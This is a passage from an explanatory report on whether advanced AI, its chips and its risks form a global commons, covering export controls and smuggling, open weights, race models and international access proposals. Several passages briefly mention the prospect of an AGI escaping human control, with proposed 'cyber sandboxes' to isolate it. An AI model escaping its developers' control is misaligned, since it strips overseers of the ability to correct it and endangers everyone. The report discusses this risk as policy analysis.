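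According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), a September 2026 indictment accuses Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, of sending more than $300 million of servers to China. American exporters did not then need a licence to ship such servers to Malaysia or Singapore, so he allegedly named customers there and had freight companies send the machines on. One packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but the indictment says a co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

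Trade statistics suggest that this route was heavily used. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of this size fits the other evidence. The US government has also stepped up prosecutions, and has charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

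Even so, the controls probably left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have bought. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two methods to estimate the country's total, which give about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure includes smuggled chips and access to Western cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies one family of AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Smugglers have to buy, hide and transport every chip, so controls can still keep millions of chips out of a country when hundreds of thousands get through.

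The US government has also allowed some advanced chips to be sold to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Rules that followed in January capped sales to China at half of what the company shipped to American customers. A US House of Representatives committee found that officials had approved nearly 880,000 H200s and similar chips for companies with links to China, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

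Beijing then held many of them back. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, because the Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without giving a reason. Both governments could decide whether the chips crossed a border because chips are physical goods, but neither could have stopped a published algorithm in the same way.

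### Renting chips in another country

A company can use a chip without owning it or being in the same country. While the United States restricted sales to China, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other Asian countries bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers over the internet. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

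The United States acted against this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or other listed countries. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also now need licences, unless only approved organisations are involved.

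The data-centre rule has a low threshold, equivalent to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that advanced models typically take tens of thousands of chips to train and run. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several connected sites. Chips already in place can also need a licence if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

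To exclude users at this distance, the US government needs to know who they are. Chip sellers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. The Bureau can't inspect every data centre in Asia, but it can threaten to cut off the chips they will need in future, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The Pacific island states had similar leverage over tuna companies.

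The government's right to exclude is less clear than its ability to do so. The Bureau had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also urged Congress to give it authority over remote access. The Bureau now maintains that its rules already covered some of these arrangements. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that Chinese firms had appeared free to rent compute abroad, at least as officials enforced the law.

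Export controls may also leave a gap inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that when a company operating in the country buys chips there, the sale is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Bureau therefore had few tools to stop foreign customers from using those chips remotely. Carnegie suggested that officials might have tolerated such access partly because it let them observe what Chinese companies were doing. If so, the government had some reason not to shut those customers out.

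Compute was still excludable in all these cases, but exclusion became more expensive the more widely it was applied. The owner of a data centre can keep people out with little more than a password system, but a government that wants to stop a whole country from using such chips needs customs officers, prosecutors and the customer records of foreign companies.

### Why publishing a model ends exclusion

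The November rule also removed an American export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of restrictions from January 2025 that the government never enforced. The United States now tries to restrict the use of chips overseas but no longer has a specific control on exporting the model weights that run on them.

A developer can withhold a closed model by keeping the only copies of its weights on its own servers. Customers send questions and get answers without receiving the weights. The developer can close a customer's account, change how the model behaves or switch it off. Garrido-Merchán describes an arrangement in between, where the developer gives the weights to approved people under contract, as a club good. That arrangement lasts only as long as no member shares the weights with outsiders.

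If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and make perfect copies. Removing the original from the internet does not remove the copies, and the developer has no list of who holds one. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the model did, so such use is hard to detect. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has no practical way to enforce it against someone who stays hidden. The developer can keep its next model closed, but it cannot take back the one it has released.

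The same asymmetry applies to theft. Smugglers have to move every chip they supply, but someone who steals a model's weights once can copy them for everybody. The victim of a chip theft also notices that the chips are gone, while a company whose weights have leaked still has the original file and may not know about the theft.

Secrecy protects a particular model better than it protects the model's abilities. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Open models catch up mostly because other developers train their own, not because closed models leak, so keeping one model secret may only briefly delay public access to similar abilities. The lag could widen if the leading open developers lost access to chips or stopped publishing.

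Open weights still do not give everyone an equal chance to use AI, because the largest models need expensive chips to run. A university without such chips can download the weights but cannot run the model, much as a country without a rocket has the right to enter orbit but no way to get there. Publishing a model makes compute more important as a means of exclusion, because compute is the remaining part that someone can withhold.

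Singh reports that Chinese developers fear an American ban on their open models. Such a ban could stop law-abiding companies in the United States from offering the models to customers, but it could not prevent people elsewhere from running copies, and it would do little against Americans who already had a copy.

### Data centres in orbit

Most data centres are inside some country's borders, so compute might seem to become a global commons if it moved outside them. Several companies want to put data centres in space, where solar panels can work almost without interruption. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite communications, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. That is about five times the number in China's filings with the ITU, and as with those filings, the number actually launched may be far smaller.

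All states may enter orbit, but that would not give them a right to use these chips. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and going into space does not change who owns it. If the United States registered the satellites, American law would apply to them as it does to a data centre in Texas, and SpaceX could refuse any customer. Smugglers would also be unable to reach the chips, although an anti-satellite weapon could still hit them.

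Orbital data centres would thus put a private good inside a global commons, like a trawler on the high seas. They would also use up space in low orbits, which states share. These orbits are a common-pool resource whatever the satellites in them are for, because each new satellite adds to the crowding and nobody can easily stop a launch.

A country with no satellites could reasonably complain that a million new ones would leave it less room. That complaint would support limiting their number or reserving some capacity for latecomers, as the ITU's members did with certain frequencies. It would not entitle the country to any of the satellites' computing time, which it would have to buy from the operator or obtain through a separate agreement.

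## Do the dangers of advanced AI make it a commons?

Few parts of AI are both depleted by use and hard to keep people from using, so the case for calling AI a commons usually rests on its dangers. An AI disaster that began in one country could harm people in every other country, and no government can rule that out by regulating only its own companies.

In *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (*The Lancet Planetary Health*, 2026), Creutzig, Denton and colleagues argue that AI "should be governed as a global commons". They sort AI's risks into social, planetary and safety domains. Risks in one domain can worsen those in another, and some share causes, such as the pursuit of monopoly power over AI. Separate rules for each domain would miss these links, so they want coordinated rules for all three, applied to data, energy and compute, which matter in every domain. They also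 want to limit agentic AI (systems that act on their own).

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a link, in which AI-generated misinformation weakens public institutions and makes them worse at overseeing the safety of AI. Daniel O'Neill and Felix Creutzig worked on both articles, and the second explains more fully why they call AI a commons.

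### What the label means in this argument

O'Neill and colleagues favour polycentric governance, in which many bodies at different levels each make some of the decisions. They take the idea from Elinor Ostrom and think it suits AI because AI is global, changes fast, involves many parties, and creates collective-action problems and externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction).

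A thing can have all of these features without being a commons. A steelworks that pollutes a river flowing into the next country creates an externality, and the two governments may need a treaty. But the steelworks is still private property, and its owner can exclude others from it.

The argument doesn't fit Buck's definition of a global commons either, because no treaty gives every state the right to use the world's data centres. Creutzig and colleagues are mainly concerned with who suffers from AI and who controls it, not with who may legally enter a domain. They use the term more like Rockström and colleagues, who call the Amazon a planetary commons because the whole world has a stake in it.

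O'Neill and colleagues also use the word "commons" to make a point about fairness. They match each problem that AI creates with a set of policies, and offer "govern AI as a global commons" as a remedy for unequal power between countries. For the arms race between technology companies, they propose democratic or not-for-profit ownership. Their commons label is mostly about who gets a say in AI and a share of its benefits, and has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

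The premises do support international rules. If risks cross borders and reinforce one another, national regulators who work separately will miss some of them. But the premises would support those rules equally well without the word "commons", which can mislead people about why the rules would work. O'Neill and colleagues suggest capping the energy that data centres use, or setting "compute budgets". A government can enforce such a cap because compute, unlike ocean fish, is easy to withhold.

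The planetary domain is the partial exception, because AI does draw on a commons there. A data centre that runs on gas-fired electricity adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, which every country uses and no country can stop others from using. That does not make AI itself a commons, just as the carbon dioxide from cement works does not make cement one.

### An additive tragedy

In a 2026 article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Agafonow and Pérez compare AI developers to shepherds who ruin an open pasture for personal gain. The developers are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. Agafonow and Pérez fear that, in the worst case, an AGI could escape human control, or a belligerent or profit-seeking group could monopolise it.

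They call this an "additive" tragedy rather than a "subtractive" one. Herdsmen take grass from a pasture until too little is left, while AI developers add risk to a world everyone has to live in. Hardin's 1968 essay had already described pollution this way, as harm to a commons from what people put into it.

Suppose that each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that n developers all avoid one is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

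| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

The 1 per cent is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. The combined risk from fifty developers is below 50 per cent because in some cases more than one of them would cause a catastrophe.

The incentives resemble those of Hardin's herdsmen. If one of the fifty gives up, it loses its entire business, but the total risk falls only from 39.5 to 38.9 per cent. Nearly all of that small benefit goes to other people.

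The numbers also depend heavily on the assumption that the developers' risks are independent. If all fifty used the same training method and the danger lay in a hidden flaw in that method, they would tend to succeed or fail together. The total risk could then stay close to 1 per cent however many developers there were. But competition may make everyone less careful. Five developers who each carry a 2 per cent risk have a combined risk of 9.6 per cent, about the same as ten who each carry a 1 per cent risk.

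The atmosphere can absorb a certain amount of some pollutants harmlessly, and each polluter uses up part of that capacity. AI developers do not deplete a limited stock of safety in the same way, because even the first portion of catastrophic risk is dangerous. A 1 per cent risk of catastrophe from the first developer is as dangerous as a 1 per cent risk from the tenth. States could agree to tolerate, say, 5 per cent in total and divide it among developers. Developers would then use up a quota, but it would exist only because the states had decided where to set it.

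In an earlier United Nations University paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) warned of a "tragedy of the commons" that threatens humanity's collective capacity to adapt to rapid technological change. AI might actually deplete this capacity, because regulators, courts and schools can cope with only so many new systems at a time, and each release may leave them less able to deal with the next. Developers can also draw on it without permission. It therefore looks much like a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense. But the scarce resource is society's ability to adapt, which other fast-moving technologies also use up, and the remedy this suggests is slower releases.

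### Who can be kept from causing the harm

No country could opt out of a worldwide catastrophe, and one country's suffering would not reduce another's. Economists call such a harm a public bad, the reverse of a public good. Governments can still keep people from causing it, as long as building a dangerous system takes thousands of advanced chips. Climate change is harder to control in this respect, because billions of people burn fuel, while only a few companies can train the most advanced models.

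Agafonow and Pérez base their main recommendation on this difference. They want governments to control critical technology, such as specialised chips, as tightly as uranium, and to let only authorised AGI laboratories have it. Limiting access to a closed group is consistent with calling the problem a global commons tragedy if the commons is the world that bears the risk, not the technology that creates it. Hardin also wanted to end open access to the commons.

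The comparison with uranium is imperfect. Banks, hospitals and universities have ordinary uses for AI chips, and American export controls have not stopped smuggling. Chip controls would also do much less to stop someone from misusing a model whose weights are public.

Licensing also does not remove the risk from the licensed laboratories. If five authorised developers each carried a 1 per cent risk, their combined risk would still be 4.9 per cent. Agafonow and Pérez therefore want the law to require "cyber sandboxes" that isolate an AGI from the outside world. These differ from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under real-world conditions.

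Agafonow and Pérez also ask whether developers could restrain themselves. They compare OpenAI with the nonprofit corporation, which AI experts have suggested as a more trustworthy kind of developer. They conclude that OpenAI's safeguards against interference from its investors have failed. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for regulating applications of AI but not the technology behind AGI.

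A better nonprofit might not be enough either. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* models an ideal case in which safe AGI products are possible and some funders will give up profit to pay for them. Even then, the organisation these funders create can't minimise the harm from other firms' unrestricted products. It can only try to win users away from those products once they exist.

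### Safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) describes the same situation in terms of safety instead of danger. If AI is safe everywhere, every country benefits, whether or not it helped to pay. Each country and company therefore has a reason to let others pay for safety, and the world gets too little of it.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety from the tools that produce it, which need not be public goods. While specialists and computers are running a safety test, for example, they aren't available for other work. But if the test prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including people who never heard of the test.

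Public goods also differ in whose effort matters. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on everyone's total effort, on the best single effort, and on the weakest link. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI:

| What the good depends on | Familiar example | Example in AI safety | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Limiting climate change | Shared standards for assessing safety | Broad participation, so that developers don't move to places with laxer rules |
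| Best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | A breakthrough in proving mathematically how a system will behave | Money and talent in a few places, then wide distribution of the result |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI | Attention to the least careful places |

Which row applies depends partly on how the risk is spread among developers. When fifty developers are equally risky, safety depends on their total effort. If four developers each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent and a fifth carries 20 per cent, the combined risk is 20.3 per cent. It would still be 20 per cent if the four careful developers eliminated their remaining risk, but it would fall to 0.5 per cent if the fifth became as careful as they are. Safety then depends on the weakest link, and a technical breakthrough would help only if the fifth developer adopted it.

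On the public-good view, safety research should be shared as widely as possible, but Blomquist and colleagues see a difficulty they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods for understanding a model's inner workings help people oversee it but may also help them build a more powerful one. Some safety work, such as plans for responding to accidents or mechanisms for shutting a system down, is easy to separate from such advances. Alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend, is much harder to separate. A government may therefore refuse to share it with a rival even when sharing would make both countries safer.

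Another of Barrett's categories, mutual restraint, covers goods that states provide by refraining from an action, such as testing nuclear weapons. If the main danger comes from competition to build AGI first, safety belongs at least partly in this category, because the competitors would provide it by holding back.

### A race between firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this competition. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe. The model assumes that firms place enormous value on coming first, and that doom hurts every firm, whichever of them causes it.

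Their main result is that if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. In the earlier arithmetic of independent 1 per cent chances, more developers also raised the risk, but that was because each newcomer brought its own chance of an accident, even if nobody was in a hurry. In the race, newcomers raise the risk by making the existing firms behave less safely.

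The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose. Below it, they expect to gain from achieving AGI. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the winner gains 100 and a catastrophe costs every firm 60, including firms that stayed out of the race. With two evenly matched firms and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, each firm can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 28. If there are five firms and they cut more corners, raising the chance to 30 per cent, each can expect 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = −4.

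All five firms would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out while the other four carry on at the same level of risk has an expected payoff of −18, because it still suffers from any catastrophe and can no longer win, so it keeps racing. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the dangers of AGI while spending billions to build it. It may also explain why they ask for regulation, since rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

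One developer's restraint can achieve more in a race of this kind than one crew's can in a fishery, because rivals respond to it differently. In the model of the bay, when four crews cut back, the fifth did best by fishing more. In the race model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from falling behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. Slowing down together is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, which seems to conflict with the finding that firms may race even when they expect to lose. The number of firms may explain part of the difference, because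 one firm's restraint removes much of the danger when it has a single rival but very little in a crowded market.

States may face the same choice as firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states that compete to deploy AGI. A state that spends longer on safety research is more likely to deploy a safe AGI, but it also gives the other state more time to win. In the model, the chance that a state's AGI is safe rises from almost zero if it deploys immediately to near certainty if it waits indefinitely.

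*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether competitors benefit from racing. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that they overestimate the rewards of winning, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. A government that raced only because it expected its rival to do so might therefore help create the competitor it feared. If this is right, telling governments they are trapped in a race could make them less safe.

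### Where the descriptions conflict

The sources disagree most sharply over how many developers there should be. Both the additive arithmetic and the race model imply that fewer would be safer, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidating the industry can improve welfare. Creutzig and colleagues, however, count the pursuit of monopoly power among the root causes of AI's risks. A single developer might have less reason to hurry but far more power over everyone else. The race model covers only the chance of catastrophe and how soon advanced AI arrives, so it can't show whether the extra safety would be worth that concentration of power.

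Limits on compute are also less straightforward than the commons argument suggests. In the race model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk of doom when there are many firms, but can lower it when there are only a few, because they can put more into safety as well as speed. A government that restricted chips to a handful of authorised laboratories, as Agafonow and Pérez propose, might then increase the risk by also capping those laboratories' compute. The compute budgets in O'Neill and colleagues' plan could still be worth having because they also serve to limit AI's energy use.

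Another disagreement concerns public laboratories. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* is more pessimistic about what a careful developer can achieve. But the papers consider different stages. A public project might change how fast firms race before anyone has AGI and still be unable to prevent harm from a dangerous product already on sale.

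If safety is a public good, that is a reason to publish safety research, but in a race, publishing research that also makes models more capable would help rivals go faster. Blomquist and colleagues suggest passing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries, or publishing general principles without the technical details. That would turn some safety knowledge into a club good, and developers outside the club, who might be the least careful, would benefit later.

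Describing a problem as shared can also obscure who is causing it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a global public good may dilute the accountability of leading developers and the states where they are based. Suppose that five leading developers each carry a 5 per cent risk and another 45 each carry a 0.01 per cent risk. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 23 per cent. Halving the leaders' risks would reduce it to 12.3 per cent, while eliminating the other 45 developers' risks would reduce it only to 22.6 per cent. If all fifty had to meet the same requirements, most of the effort would go to developers who hardly affect the combined risk.

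IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a commentary on the UN Security Council's September 2026 meeting on AI, makes a similar complaint about governments. Many members insisted that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies, and no one answered the question of who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules where these can work, as states did with nuclear power and aviation, because it stays clear who is responsible. They also cite the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. Developing countries had feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation, and they may have the same fear about AI safety rules. For AI, the principle could mean that the heaviest duties fall on the companies that train the most powerful models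 and on their governments, while a country that only uses those models might have to do little more than report accidents.

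## What has been proposed to open AI or compute to every state?

No treaty gives every state a right to use advanced AI or the chips it runs on. Several writers and governments want to move in that direction, often citing the high seas, the seabed or outer space as a precedent. But they mean different things by "sharing" AI. A country could receive a copy of a model, time on someone else's chips, useful data, part of the profits, or only a voice in making the rules.

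### Data and AI as a global commons

Amandeep Gill argued in *Aligning AI Governance Globally* (2021) that governments should treat data and AI as a global commons, because harm or abuse in one country "will muddy the waters for everyone". He had worked for a UN panel on digital cooperation and later became the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies.

Gill is as concerned about waste as about harm. He thinks regulators concentrate on the misuse of data and neglect "missed use", where useful data exists but nobody can access it, and "missing data", which nobody has collected. For example, laboratories run about 3.6 billion blood counts a year. Doctors look at some of the results from the tests they order, and the machines later delete the rest, although the deleted data might reveal the start of an epidemic.

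Gill mentions the tragedy of the commons, but too few people use the blood counts, which is the opposite of the problem with Hardin's pasture. One person's use of the counts would leave no less for anyone else. In economists' terms, they are a potential public good that someone is withholding or discarding.

Gill takes his remedy from the UN panel, which proposed "common rails" and "guard rails". The common rails are datasets, standards and software that people anywhere can build on, and the guard rails are rules against harm. Gill opposes giving one world body control of data and algorithms because he thinks it would stifle innovation and endanger personal freedom. He would reserve binding international rules for exceptional cases such as autonomous weapons, and leave most other matters to national law and industry standards.

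Gill and Germann (2021), in *Conceptual and normative approaches to AI governance for a global digital ecosystem*, suggest that institutions in different countries agree on a research question and design without merging their records. Hospitals, for example, could study antibiotic resistance together and share what they learn, while each kept its own records and could refuse to release them. The aim is to stop a division of labour in which poor countries supply the problems and the data while rich ones supply the algorithms.

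Gill also wants countries to share computing infrastructure, because many researchers in the global South have no access to powerful computers. He adds that a shared system can have security and quality checks built in. An operator could then make good practice a condition of access, much as ports make compliance with pollution rules a condition of entry for ships.

### The Outer Space Treaty as a model

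Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, recommends the Outer Space Treaty as an example for AI in *Lessons from history* (2020). She points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the treaty in the middle of the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. The treaty was short because it covered only what governments could accept at the time, which she considers a strength. She admits that its drafters did not foresee cheap launches or private companies that could reach space on their own.

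The treaty was also firmer than most statements about AI. A Quartz article contrasts the treaty's flat ban on military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies with the OECD's principle that AI should benefit people and the planet. In the same article, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation argues that any first treaty on AI would soon be out of date, so governments would also need a body that could revise the rules.

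In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Harding still preferred the comparison with space. She called talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China "a self-fulfilling prophecy". *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar objection.

She goes further than the treaty's text when she takes it to mean that the exploration and exploitation of space belong to the world rather than to any nation or company. Martinez and Johnson read the treaty as giving each state a freedom to use space, which is weaker than a share in space.

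The treaty also opened space to every state without requiring the United States to carry other countries' astronauts. An exact copy for AI would give every state the freedom to develop AI, which states already have. It would matter most if it also guaranteed the freedom to buy chips, because the United States would then lose its right to refuse to sell them, but Harding does not propose this. Her analogy works better as an argument for restraint, since governments in 1967 gave up certain uses of space before they had much to lose by doing so.

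### Sharing the benefits instead of the technology

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty of the kind that states use for climate change. Governments would first agree on aims and procedures, and then negotiate detailed protocols one at a time. Three of the possible protocols concern benefits:

- **Access.** States would help people everywhere to get safe AI tools and the skills to use them. Only 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe, so a free chatbot would not reach most Africans.
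- **Global public goods.** Governments would subsidise the use of advanced AI to develop things like vaccines and green technology, which private companies have too little reason to provide.
- **Benefit-sharing.** Taxes, transfers or subsidised goods would spread the income from AI more evenly between countries.

The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, could be one source of money. AI companies would promise to donate all profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That is about $1 trillion a year, more profit than any company has ever made, so the promise costs nothing today. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think companies and governments are more likely to accept and keep such promises if they make them before the gains arrive.

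Making a company pay would be difficult once it earned more than $1 trillion a year, because it would then be one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

Benefit-sharing leaves the owner's right to exclude intact, because a country can receive a vaccine or a payment without access to the model behind it. Another part of the plan, a safety protocol, would restrict both that right and everyone's freedom to build AI systems. Systems that pose a manageable risk would require licences, and their developers would have to protect the weights from theft. More dangerous systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until they became safer.

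Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to give the safety protocol early priority, partly because every country wants to avoid a catastrophe. They say work on the other protocols could go on at the same time. But agreement on money usually takes longer, so poorer countries might be bound by the restrictions years before they see any benefits.

### Access in return for safety rules

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, tries to avoid this by putting both in a single bargain. It proposes binding rules only for the most powerful AI systems, to prevent loss of human control and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as testing methods, and decide everything else for themselves.

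Daniel Stauffacher's model is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, and each kept control over its other banks.

Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject even these narrow rules unless they also gain access to AI. Otherwise, the countries that already have the technology will seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He cites as a precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. Article IV promised them peaceful nuclear technology, but many countries in the global South believe the nuclear powers never properly delivered it. He therefore wants access to AI to be funded and to start early.

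He suggests three forms of access. Countries could adapt existing open models to their own languages, laws and farming conditions, which costs far less than training new ones. Neighbouring countries could pool money for a regional computing centre. Development banks could pay for open models that anyone may use, such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities published with its weights, data and training methods.

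Donated machines are useless without reliable power, network connections and engineers, so Stauffacher wants development banks to fund all of these together. Security is another reason he gives for countries to have their own machines. He writes that in June 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

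The nuclear comparison is imperfect because many states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a weapon they could have built, whereas few countries could train a leading AI model today. The United States and China would therefore accept most of the restrictions and also be asked to provide much of the access. In return, they would gain some assurance that developers could not escape the rules by moving abroad. That assurance will matter more if the ability to build powerful AI spreads, as Stauffacher expects.

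His plan also has to reconcile open models with binding rules. He says the rules should apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. But once a developer has published a model, nobody can impose new conditions on every copy. Epoch AI estimated that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, open models will soon reach any fixed capability level that triggers the rules. States would then have to stop developers from publishing new open models above that level, or raise the level.

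The four proposals differ in who would pay and who would lose control:

| Proposal | What states would share | Who would pay | Who would lose a right to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill | Research results, standards, some data and computing | Not specified | Holders of useful data, if regulators made them open it |
| Harding | Basic rules for AI | Governments, for the negotiations | No owner of models or chips |
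| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | AI tools, useful products and income | AI companies and governments | Nobody under the benefit protocols |
| Stauffacher | Open models, regional computing and language data | Development banks and donor governments | No owner of closed models |

None of these proposals would give every state a legal right to use the best models or the chips that run them. They would not make frontier AI a global commons by Buck's definition, even though Gill uses the term.

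### What the United Nations has set up

UN members have so far created ways to share knowledge about AI and discuss rules for it. In 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

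The panel has 40 members and released its first, preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that AI's abilities were advancing rapidly and listed risks ranging from misinformation to systems that people might struggle to control. The published report is a public good in the economists' sense.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva a few days later. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* notes that the dialogue is meant to shape future rules rather than produce a binding treaty. Every country can attend the next meeting in New York. However, the same article reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for all other countries.

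The UN also supports a network of centres that help countries build AI skills. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July, according to WAM's *Guterres* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the network had 27 centres in five regions by 23 November.

Funding for hardware has made less progress. Secretary-General António Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI that would help developing countries build infrastructure and skills. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for it, but in November he was still describing it as a proposal.

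### Chinese, Indian and other initiatives

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The organisation will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is safe and fair AI that benefits all humanity.

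In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua describes the organisation as a step towards making AI "an international public good". It also quotes President Xi Jinping describing the organisation as an answer to the call of the global South. The article doesn't mention a budget, shared computers or terms for countries that want to join later.

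The kind of good the organisation provides will depend on those details. If it publishes models and training materials for everyone, they will be public goods in the economists' sense. If it reserves computing time for its members, they will have something closer to an international commons, even if the founding agreement refers to all of humanity. China's strongest claim to be providing a public good is that its companies have already published the weights of several leading models, separately from the organisation.

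The declaration from India's AI summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, endorsed a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI and a "Global AI Impact Commons". This commons is a collection of AI applications that have worked in one place and that other countries could copy, so it offers know-how rather than computing power. The IndiaAI Mission provides public access to computing, but only within India. Stauffacher cites it as a template for other countries.

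A joint appeal from Finland and Norway in September 2026 called for control of the most advanced AI models. It also asked governments to make sure that every region has scientific capacity, expertise and trusted ways of evaluating AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). This is a more modest kind of access than owning a model, but a country that could test a foreign model would no longer have to take the developer's word that it was safe. Asianet Newsable names Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Germany among the supporters, but not the United States or China.

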